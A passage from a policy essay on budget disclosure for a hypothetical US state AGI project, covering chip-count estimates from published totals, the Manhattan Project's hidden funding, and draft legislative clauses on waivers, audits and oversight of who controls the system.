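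The Genesis Mission's funding is also far below the Manhattan Project's. *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that about 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion. Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. In November, Senate appropriators proposed capping Genesis work in three of the department's offices at about $467.8 million.

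Even for this open program, the appropriation leaves out a lot. In *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, Wilkinson (2026) reported in October that companies have promised $2.5 billion, nearly all of it in AI tools and computing credits. Chips that a company lends to the government do not appear in the sum Congress votes.

No government seems to be running a crash program to build AGI, at least openly.

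### Why the intelligence precedent fits badly

Officials could not hide an AGI project inside a published intelligence total if the project grew to $60 billion a year in three equal annual steps. It would add $20 billion to the total each year, whereas the NIP usually changes by about $2.6 billion. That is more than three times the largest rise in the NIP since 2007. At full size, the project would cost 82 percent as much as the whole NIP did in fiscal 2025.

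Tenet worried that a change in the total could be traced to a particular program. That worry would apply more strongly to an AGI project, because a separate total for the project would cover only one program. If the project was growing quickly, it might also go a long time without a year in which its budget changed as little as the intelligence budget did in 1998, when Tenet was willing to release the figure.

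An AGI project would also spend its money differently from the intelligence agencies. Most of it would go to computing, so a rival could use the published total and two rough guesses to make a fair estimate of how much computing the project was buying.

### From dollars to chips

The inputs in this first illustration are assumptions. Suppose a government publishes a total of $60 billion for one year of its AGI project. It spends 60 to 80 percent of the money on computing and pays $30,000 to $50,000 for each installed chip, which includes the chip's share of the server and network around it. Then:

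chips bought = total × computing share ÷ price per installed chip

At the low end, 60 percent of $60 billion is $36 billion, which buys 720,000 chips at $50,000 each. At the high end, 80 percent is $48 billion, which buys 1.6 million chips at $30,000 each.

Published estimates fall within these ranges. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) assumed that hardware makes up about 80 percent of the cost of AI computing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that a large data center costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion (68 percent) for computing hardware.

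Berg and Ho based the price on Nvidia's H100, an older chip that analysts still use as a unit of computing power. They estimated that a dollar spent on H100s buys about 22 billion operations a second. One H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second, which implies a price of about $45,000 per chip.

| Total for the year | Computing share | Price per chip | Chips bought |
|---|---|---|---|
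| $60 billion | 60% | $50,000 | 720,000 |
| $60 billion | 80% | $30,000 | 1.6 million |
| $60 billion | 68% | $45,000 | About 910,000 |
| $122 billion | 68% | $45,000 | About 1.8 million |
| $244 billion | 68% | $45,000 | About 3.7 million |

The two larger totals also come from Berg and Ho. At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of US economic output, equivalent to about $122 billion in 2025. NASA's budget at the peak of the Apollo program was 0.8 percent, equivalent to about $244 billion.

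Of the two guesses, the price matters more, because its assumed range changes the number of chips by a factor of 1.67, while the range for the computing share changes it by 1.33. But a rival who did not know the total would have to guess that too, and $244 billion buys about four times as many chips as $60 billion. A published total would therefore be informative here, because it would remove the largest of the three uncertainties.

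The rival would still have to use a chip share and a price per chip that cover the same equipment. Bernstein, an investment research firm, estimated that the main AI chips alone take about 39 percent of a data center's cost, according to the blog techflie (2025). Servers, networks and buildings account for much of the rest. An analyst who applied that 39 percent to a $60 billion total, but used a price per chip that already includes servers, would get 520,000 chips instead of the correct 910,000.

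Chips also improve, and Berg and Ho assumed that the computing power a dollar buys grows by 30 percent a year. At that rate, an H100's worth of computing would cost about $31,000 by the end of 2026, and $60 billion would buy the equivalent of 1.3 million H100s.

Not knowing whether the government buys or rents its chips could cause a much bigger error. Berg and Ho spread the cost of hardware over four years. If the government rented chips for a quarter of their price each year, it could use about 3.6 million for the same $60 billion, less whatever the owner took as profit. If it bought them, it would keep them, so the rival would have to add up several years of totals to find out how many the project owned.

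The government might also take over chips that companies had already paid for. Berg and Ho estimated that a national project could have the equivalent of 27 million H100s by the end of 2027, but only if it brought most of the country's AI computing under one organization. If the chips cost the Treasury little in the year the government seized them, the published total would badly understate the project's size.

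A rival may be able to estimate the number of chips without the published total, because 910,000 H100s would draw more than a gigawatt and Epoch AI already uses satellite images and permits to track data centers of that size.

### From chips to capability

A few years ago, the amount of computing used to train a model was a reasonable guide to what the model could do. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, 90 to 99 percent of that computing went into pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of data. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that this guide has become less reliable. Developers now get large gains from later stages of training, from data that other models generate, and from distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one.

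Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave new evidence of this on December 4, 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Public estimates of the computing behind the company's models had usually been too high.

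The project in the illustration would have far more computing than that. If its 910,000 H100s ran at 40 percent of their maximum speed, as Berg and Ho assume, they could perform 10^26 operations in a little over three days. In a year the project could train more than a hundred models on that scale, or one model with vastly more computing. It could also use most of its chips to run experiments or AI systems it had already trained. The total would not show how the project was using its chips.

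The same arithmetic shows that a dangerous project might need only a small budget. A government would need about 29,000 H100s to perform 10^26 operations in 100 days. If each H100 costs $45,000 and computing makes up 68 percent of the total cost, the chips and their data center would cost about $1.9 billion, which is less than the NIP usually changes from one year to the next.

This price covers the final training run but not the research that made it possible. Kaplan still considered computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in any single run, but would still need a great deal of computing for experiments. A government that copied other people's methods could skip many of those experiments.

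More chips speed up research, but probably with diminishing returns. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli 2026) discusses a model in which the pace of progress depends on research computing raised to the power of 0.45. If that is right, doubling computing alone speeds up progress by about 37 percent. A rival who could not tell whether the project had 720,000 chips or 1.6 million would not know which of two paces its research was moving at, the faster being about 43 percent above the slower.

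Uncertainty about algorithms is much larger. An older estimate was that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability fell by a factor of about three each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated a factor of 16 to 60, using models from 2023 to 2025. These figures are for the computing needed to match what someone else has already achieved, which is easier than advancing the frontier. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found faster improvement than earlier estimates, but was broadly consistent with them. A threefold and a sixtyfold improvement differ by a factor of 20 after one year, while the chip counts in the illustration differ by a factor of 2.2.

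A rival would therefore gain more from the project's methods than from its budget. Anthropic seems to see its own secrets this way. When the evaluation group METR examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers." Yet Anthropic chose to publish a snapshot of how it allocates its computing in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. A government's judgment of what helps an enemy probably overlaps a good deal, though not completely, with a company's judgment of what helps its competitors.

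### What the Manhattan Project hid

People who want a state AGI project often compare it to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The Manhattan Project is a precedent for secrecy, because officials hid its cost from nearly all of Congress.

Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime scientific research, told President Roosevelt at the end of 1942 that building an atomic bomb would cost $400 million, and that defending the request before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy." Wellerstein (2011), in *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget*, quotes the letter and notes that the project eventually cost about $2 billion.

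The War Department first paid for the Manhattan Project with money that Congress had approved for other things, mainly the Army Corps of Engineers and "expediting production." By 1944 this was no longer enough, so Congress approved $800 million for the bomb under the heading of expediting production. Only seven or eight members knew what the money was for. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the *New York Times* reporter Catie Edmondson describes how officials briefed them. One senator got a phone call an hour before the meeting and was told not to tell even his staff where he was going. Edmondson read the floor debates in both chambers and found no real discussion of the item.

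This became harder as the project grew. In February 1945 the under secretary of war, Robert Patterson, warned his superior of a "growing restlessness and impatience" in Congress. The project's sites employed 120,000 people, and legislators were hearing rumors of waste from their constituents. The War Department had already refused to let Senator Harry Truman's investigating committee visit the plant in Washington State. Representative Albert Engel, who sat on the subcommittee for military appropriations, was now threatening to demand an investigation.

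Patterson (1945) was more willing to reveal the project's cost than its purpose. He had told a House subcommittee in closed session that the project had spent $1.2 billion, and then declined to answer several other questions. He recommended showing Engel roughly how much had gone to land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel for a while. He evidently thought a few more members could know these figures without learning about the bomb, though he was not offering to publish them.

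The total was worth hiding from Germany mainly because the project itself was secret. Before the war, nobody was sure that an atomic bomb was possible. StrategyPage's *Procurement* (2007) argues that knowing about the American spending would have given the Germans valuable evidence that it was. A budget line for an atomic bomb would have given them that evidence at almost any size, but a line of $800 million for expediting production did not.

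Secrecy also protected the project from Congress. According to Wellerstein, Bush feared that no appropriations committee would accept that the bomb was more than science fiction. He was probably right, but that was a reason to avoid a vote and had nothing to do with what Germany might have learned. Secrecy also meant that almost nobody in Congress could ask why the cost had risen fivefold. It did not stop Soviet spies inside the project from getting technical information that no budget figure could have given them.

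A published total for a state AGI project would show rivals that the government had decided to pay for it and how fast the spending was growing. Rivals would already have signs that AGI might be possible, because several companies say openly that they are trying to build it and the scale of investment is public. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts US investment in AI data centers, hardware and networks at 1.4 percent of economic output in early 2026, more than three times the Manhattan Project's share at its peak.

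If the government wanted to keep the project's existence secret, it would have to hide the total too, and the Manhattan Project is a precedent for doing so. That precedent is a poor argument for hiding the cost of a project the government has already announced.

### Reassuring rivals or speeding up a race

Whether a published total would reassure a rival government depends on what that government already believes the project costs. If it thinks the cost is somewhere between $30 billion and $240 billion a year, and plans for the highest figure, an official total of $60 billion might lead it to spend less on its own project. If its highest guess had been $40 billion, the same total would be a reason to spend more.

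Fear of a rival whose progress was unknown helped drive the Manhattan Project. Edmondson says that officials went to Congress in 1944 partly because they worried that Germany was moving faster. Germany was far behind, and an accurate figure for its spending might have eased that worry, if anyone in Washington had believed it. But when American investigators learned late that year that Germany was not close to building a bomb, work in the United States continued. By then the project had momentum and officials had other uses for the bomb in mind, so the reassurance came too late to make much difference.

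A low total would also be hard to trust. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic's figures were bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because dangerous systems might soon need less computing than the monitors would notice. Another user replied that covert projects now looked easier. Vladimir Nesov was less alarmed, and pointed out in his reply that Anthropic's statement covered most but not all of its 2026 models, so the strongest might well have used more than 10^26 operations.

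The discussion was about computing, but it also applies to budgets. If a good model needed $60 billion of hardware, a published total of $5 billion would be real evidence that a government was not close to building one, but if $1.9 billion of hardware is enough for the final training run, the same total would be weak evidence of that. A suspicious rival would also consider that the figure might leave out borrowed chips or a second program under another name.

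A high total is easier to believe than a low one, since few governments are likely to exaggerate what they spend on a secret weapon. A government might do so to discourage competitors, an effect Senator Proxmire thought a large intelligence figure could have. But in a race to AGI, a rival that believed it was falling behind might just as easily speed up its own project.

Two AI companies recently exchanged similar disclosures. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan published Anthropic's record within two weeks, writing that he was "responding in kind." Both men presented their disclosures as a way to help slow down AI development. But according to 凤凰网, Anthropic's charts also showed an unreleased model from November that scored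 well above its best public one, which a competitor could take as a reason to speed up. Rival governments may also be less interested in slowing down than these companies say they are.

An AGI project's budget would probably rise quickly for several years, so publishing the total would alarm rivals more often than it reassured them. But without a published total, rivals who learned of the project from spies or data center construction would be alarmed anyway, and might overestimate the spending.

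A foreign government may have less to fear from the state's own spending than from Washington taking control of AI companies' chips. The companies' capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, and $60 billion is about 6 percent of that. Washington could take control of the chips without much change in the published total.

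## Writing a disclosure rule for a state AGI project

Congress could not adapt section 601 to an AGI project just by changing the program's name. The section assumes that the law already defines the program, the money comes from appropriations, and one official can add it up. A state AGI project might not fit any of these assumptions, especially if companies helped pay for it.

### The bills before Congress

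The main AI bills in Congress in late 2026 are about regulating companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The comparison mentions no duty for the government to publish what it spends on building its own AI.

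An earlier Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (AGORA, 2025), would also have left that gap. It would have had the Energy Department set up a program to test advanced AI systems. It also called for a plan for permanent oversight, with proposals for continuous monitoring of AI hardware.

These bills might not work well on a government project. The July version of the FRONTIER Act defined a developer as an entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce," according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), and a secret federal laboratory could argue that it doesn't operate in commerce. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would be outsiders at a company, but at a state project they would work for the same president as the developers. The government would then be policing itself, which Representative Sara Jacobs opposed for companies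 when she said "No industry gets to police itself" in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) examines what would happen if the US government took direct control of AGI development, and proposes seven safety features. But no published proposal seems to explain how a government should disclose such a project's budget, so the clauses below are illustrative and do not come from an actual bill.

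### Which work counts

Section 601 uses the National Security Act's definition of the National Intelligence Program, but no comparable definition exists for AGI. If Congress applied the disclosure rule to a single named office, officials could lower the reported total by moving work elsewhere. They could also avoid a rule that applied to "AGI" by saying they were building something else.

A computing threshold looks more objective, but a government could probably build a very capable system without crossing the one in the July version of the FRONTIER Act. That version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less computing than that.

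It would be safer to define the project by its purpose and cost. The law could cover all work that any department does or supports to build or improve general-purpose AI systems and to run the resulting systems, if the combined cost exceeds $100 million a year. The threshold needs to be that low because the project could rent its hardware instead of buying it. The chips and data center for the 100-day training run described earlier would cost about $1.9 billion to buy, but only about $130 million to rent for those 100 days, if a year's rent is a quarter of the purchase price.

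The total should include running costs because more computing can make a finished system more powerful. *How to make the future better*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that after AGI, whoever can spend the most on running AI will have access to the greatest cognitive abilities. If the law required disclosure of development spending only, the published total could fall just as the government started using its system.

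The law should count every cost that supports the project, whichever account the money comes from, so that officials can't hide costs in other departments. If the Pentagon guards the data center and the Energy Department supplies the electricity, the AGI total should include both costs. Anything the NSA spends on the project would appear in both the NIP total and the AGI total, so readers should not add the two together.

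Congress has had trouble with a similar total, for counterterrorism spending. The National Counterterrorism Center produces an annual report that compares this spending with the government's counterterrorism strategy. In a 2019 law, printed in the U.S. Code as a note to section 3306, Congress acknowledged "the difficulty of compiling and releasing" comprehensive figures. The law required only a yearly briefing to the intelligence committees on whether the government could publish the report and other information. Counterterrorism spending is hard to separate out because many of the people who do the work also have other duties. An AGI project's spending should be easier to add up, because most of it would go to chips, buildings and electricity at a small number of sites.

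Officials will sometimes have good reasons to change what the total includes. When they change it, the law should require them to publish the previous year's total under both the old and new definitions. Readers could then tell a spending cut from a transfer like the one between the NIP and the MIP described earlier.

### Three totals for one project

Suppose Congress appropriates $20 billion for a project, and partner companies invest $50 billion of their own. The government also provides $10 billion of support in kind, such as land, electricity and time on other departments' computers. The disclosed total could be as low as $20 billion or as high as $80 billion, depending on whether the law counts the companies' investment and the in-kind support.

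| What the law counts | Sum, $ billions | Published total |
|---|---|---|
| Money appropriated for the project | 20 | $20 billion |
| All government support | 20 + 10 | $30 billion |
| All resources, public and private | 20 + 10 + 50 | $80 billion |

Section 601 requires disclosure of the "aggregate amount of funds appropriated," so a project rule with the same wording would disclose the $20 billion figure. The figure would be accurate, but anyone who took it for the cost of the whole project would miss three-quarters of the resources. With the computing share and chip price used earlier, $20 billion would buy about 300,000 H100s, while the full $80 billion would buy about 1.2 million.

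The smallest total can even fall while the project grows. Suppose that Congress cuts the appropriation to $15 billion the next year, the companies raise their investment to $70 billion, and the in-kind support stays the same. The published appropriation would fall by 25 percent while the project grew by 19 percent, to $95 billion.

The law should therefore require all three totals. Taxpayers can see from the second what they are contributing, and from the third how big the project is. Publishing the third would help a rival estimate how much computing the project could buy, but a foreign government can watch data centers go up by satellite, so it is less likely than an ordinary voter to mistake $20 billion for the whole cost. If only one company took part, anyone could also subtract the government's share from the third total to find that company's investment. To limit what is revealed, the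 law could allow a range for the private money instead of an exact sum.

Officials need to put a dollar value on the in-kind support. The price the project would have had to pay on the open market is a better measure than what the government originally paid, which might be almost nothing for land it has owned for a century or for chips it has seized. The same rule should apply to computing that companies donate, since a company that values its own gift might use list prices that few large customers pay. Donated computing should be counted with the private money. If companies had provided the $10 billion of in-kind support in the example, the second total would be only $20 billion, but the third would still be $80 billion.

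A total based on appropriations would leave out most of the money the government lends. Federal budget rules record a loan at its estimated long-term cost to the government, not its face value. If the Treasury lent a company $10 billion and expected to lose 5 percent of it, the budget would show about $500 million. The law should require a separate line for the amount lent, because the company would have the full $10 billion to spend on chips.

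Tax relief is harder to include without counting money twice. A 10 percent tax credit on the companies' $50 billion would cost the government $5 billion. Adding that to the project's total would count it twice, because the credit repays part of what the companies have already spent. The total would stay at $80 billion, but the government's share would rise from $30 billion to $35 billion, and the companies' would fall to $45 billion. Stock purchases can cause the same problem. If the government used $5 billion of its appropriation to buy stock in a partner, and the partner counted that money in its $50 billion, the actual total would be $75 billion.

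Some company equipment would also serve ordinary customers. If the project used 60 percent of a company's data center, the law should count 60 percent of the data center's cost. Otherwise companies could make the project look much larger by including their commercial investment, or much smaller by classifying all the shared equipment as commercial.

The law must also specify whether to count money when Congress provides it or when officials spend it. Section 601 uses appropriations, which work fairly well for agencies with similar costs every year. But Congress might give an AGI project $60 billion at once to build data centers over three years. Appropriations would then be $60 billion in the first year and nothing in the next two, while spending might be $20 billion each year. Appropriations alone would make a steadily growing project look as if it had stopped, and the public couldn't learn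 the size of the commitment from spending figures until most of the money was gone. The law should require both figures, as well as the president's request.

### When to publish, and who adds it up

Under section 601's schedule, the request for fiscal 2029 would normally come out in February 2028 and the appropriation by October 30, 2029, about 20 months later. That is slow for a project that might double in size in a year.

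Members of Congress need a figure before they vote. The president should publish the request for the coming year together with the latest estimate for the current year, including the companies' planned investment. Officials should publish a new figure within 30 days if Congress later adds money through a supplemental act, or if transfers raise the total by 10 percent or more. They could still publish a final total after the year ends, once they have had time to check it.

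Monthly or quarterly totals would help Congress a little more than an annual one, but they could show rivals when the project was buying large batches of chips. An annual total with updates for large changes seems a reasonable compromise.

The director of OMB is better placed than the DNI to publish the total, even though President Trump chose the DNI and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in October 2026 to lead the White House's new "Super Intelligence Force" on AI (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The DNI manages only the national intelligence budget, and an AGI project could draw money from several departments that have little to do with intelligence. The OMB director has a better view of spending across the government. Because the OMB director also works for the president, the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, should check the figure.

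### Who may withhold the figure, and for how long

Section 601's waiver lets the president withhold a total without telling the public. It also lets the president "postpone" a disclosure without setting a new date, so a postponement could last indefinitely.

Copying this waiver for an AGI project would be risky. The president only has to say that disclosure "would damage national security." Under Tenet's reasoning about trends, a fast-growing project could meet that standard every year. The law should require the president personally to identify serious damage that disclosing the total itself would cause, beyond any caused by what rivals could already learn from public information. The president should also have to publish a short statement that a waiver is in force, and send the detailed reasons and the secret total to every committee that oversees or funds the project.

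A waiver could expire after six months unless Congress passed a law to extend it. Congress could not let a committee cancel the waiver, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot overturn an executive decision without passing a law. An expiry date avoids this problem and would require the president to win a vote in Congress to keep the total secret for longer.

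A second, secret project is harder to deal with. Officials would be publishing a false total if they left it out, but including it might cause a large jump that exposes it. A public waiver might also expose it. The law could let officials leave the project out as long as they said the total was incomplete. This would warn foreign governments that something was missing, but it is better than an official total that nobody can trust.

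### If no figure appears

Section 601 has no penalty for missing the deadline. For an AGI project, Congress could write into the law an explicit right to sue for anyone who asked for the total and did not get it. This might also overcome the standing problem that stopped Richardson. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), a useful precedent, the Supreme Court let voters sue for information that they said campaign finance law required a lobbying group to disclose. A judge might still be reluctant to order the release of a figure that the president called secret.

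Congress could also use a quicker remedy, making the last 10 percent of the project's appropriation unavailable until officials publish the total or the president announces a waiver. In the example, that would hold back $2 billion without a lawsuit. But $2 billion is only 2.5 percent of the project's $80 billion, so its managers might choose to do without it. To put pressure on a project that is mostly private, the law would also have to make the partnership contracts conditional on disclosure. It would have to require the companies to report their spending in any case, because OMB could not calculate the full total without those reports.

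None of this ensures that the published number is right. To check it, the Comptroller General would need access to the project's accounts. The rule for intelligence agencies is a poor model, because section 3308 of title 50 has the DNI write the directive that governs the Comptroller General's access to their information, after consulting the Comptroller General. An AGI law should set the terms of access itself, so that nobody connected with the project can decide what the auditors see. It could keep the existing rule that auditors who reveal secrets face the same penalties as the agency's staff.

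### The appearance of accountability

A carefully audited total could still make the project look more accountable than it is. It would not show who controlled the AI system, what instructions it followed or what the government planned to do with it. A project supervised by Congress and the courts could publish the same $80 billion total as one loyal only to the president.

This matters more for AGI than for most government programs. *How to make the future better* warns that the military and the whole economy "can in principle be aligned to a single person." Making a system obey one person might add almost nothing to its cost, so even a detailed budget might not show it. In a milder example, the published intelligence totals could not reveal the NSA's phone records program.

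Supporters of a published total can reply that it would give Congress and the public a reason to ask for more detail. A member of Congress who learned that the project's budget had grown from $20 billion to $80 billion could demand an explanation without revealing any secrets. They are right, but people have asked for more detail about the intelligence budget for years and mostly have not received it. The reply is stronger if the law requires an answer. For example, if the total rose by more than 25 percent, the law could require the head of the project to explain the increase at a public hearing within 60 days. A similar rule for military intelligence would have applied to the 49 percent increase in the 2027 request.

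The project would still need other checks on how the government uses the system. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from the research organization Forethought, argues that the existing checks are weak. Companies often can't see how officials use their models, because government contracts may forbid them to keep any data. Legislatures often lack the access and skills to investigate. And if AI systems replace government employees, nobody may be left to refuse an unlawful order. Forethought wants stronger oversight between the branches of government, including new tools for auditing automated agencies and more use of AI by legislatures.

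The most direct check on who controls the system would be a published specification of how it should behave, including whose orders it follows and which orders it must refuse. In its proposals on automated AI research, IFP, a think tank, recommends that Congress require transparency about such specifications, incident reporting, and whistleblower protection. A state project would need the same rules, and independent testers would have to confirm that the system followed its specification. Whistleblowers would be especially important if someone had secretly given the system different instructions.

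The testers should report to Congress as well as the president. The White House's AI force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues, and a state project should face a similar requirement. The cost would be small compared with the project's. IFP wants at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that would set limits on AI development under the SAFE AI Act. That is about 0.4 percent of the $20 billion appropriation in the example.
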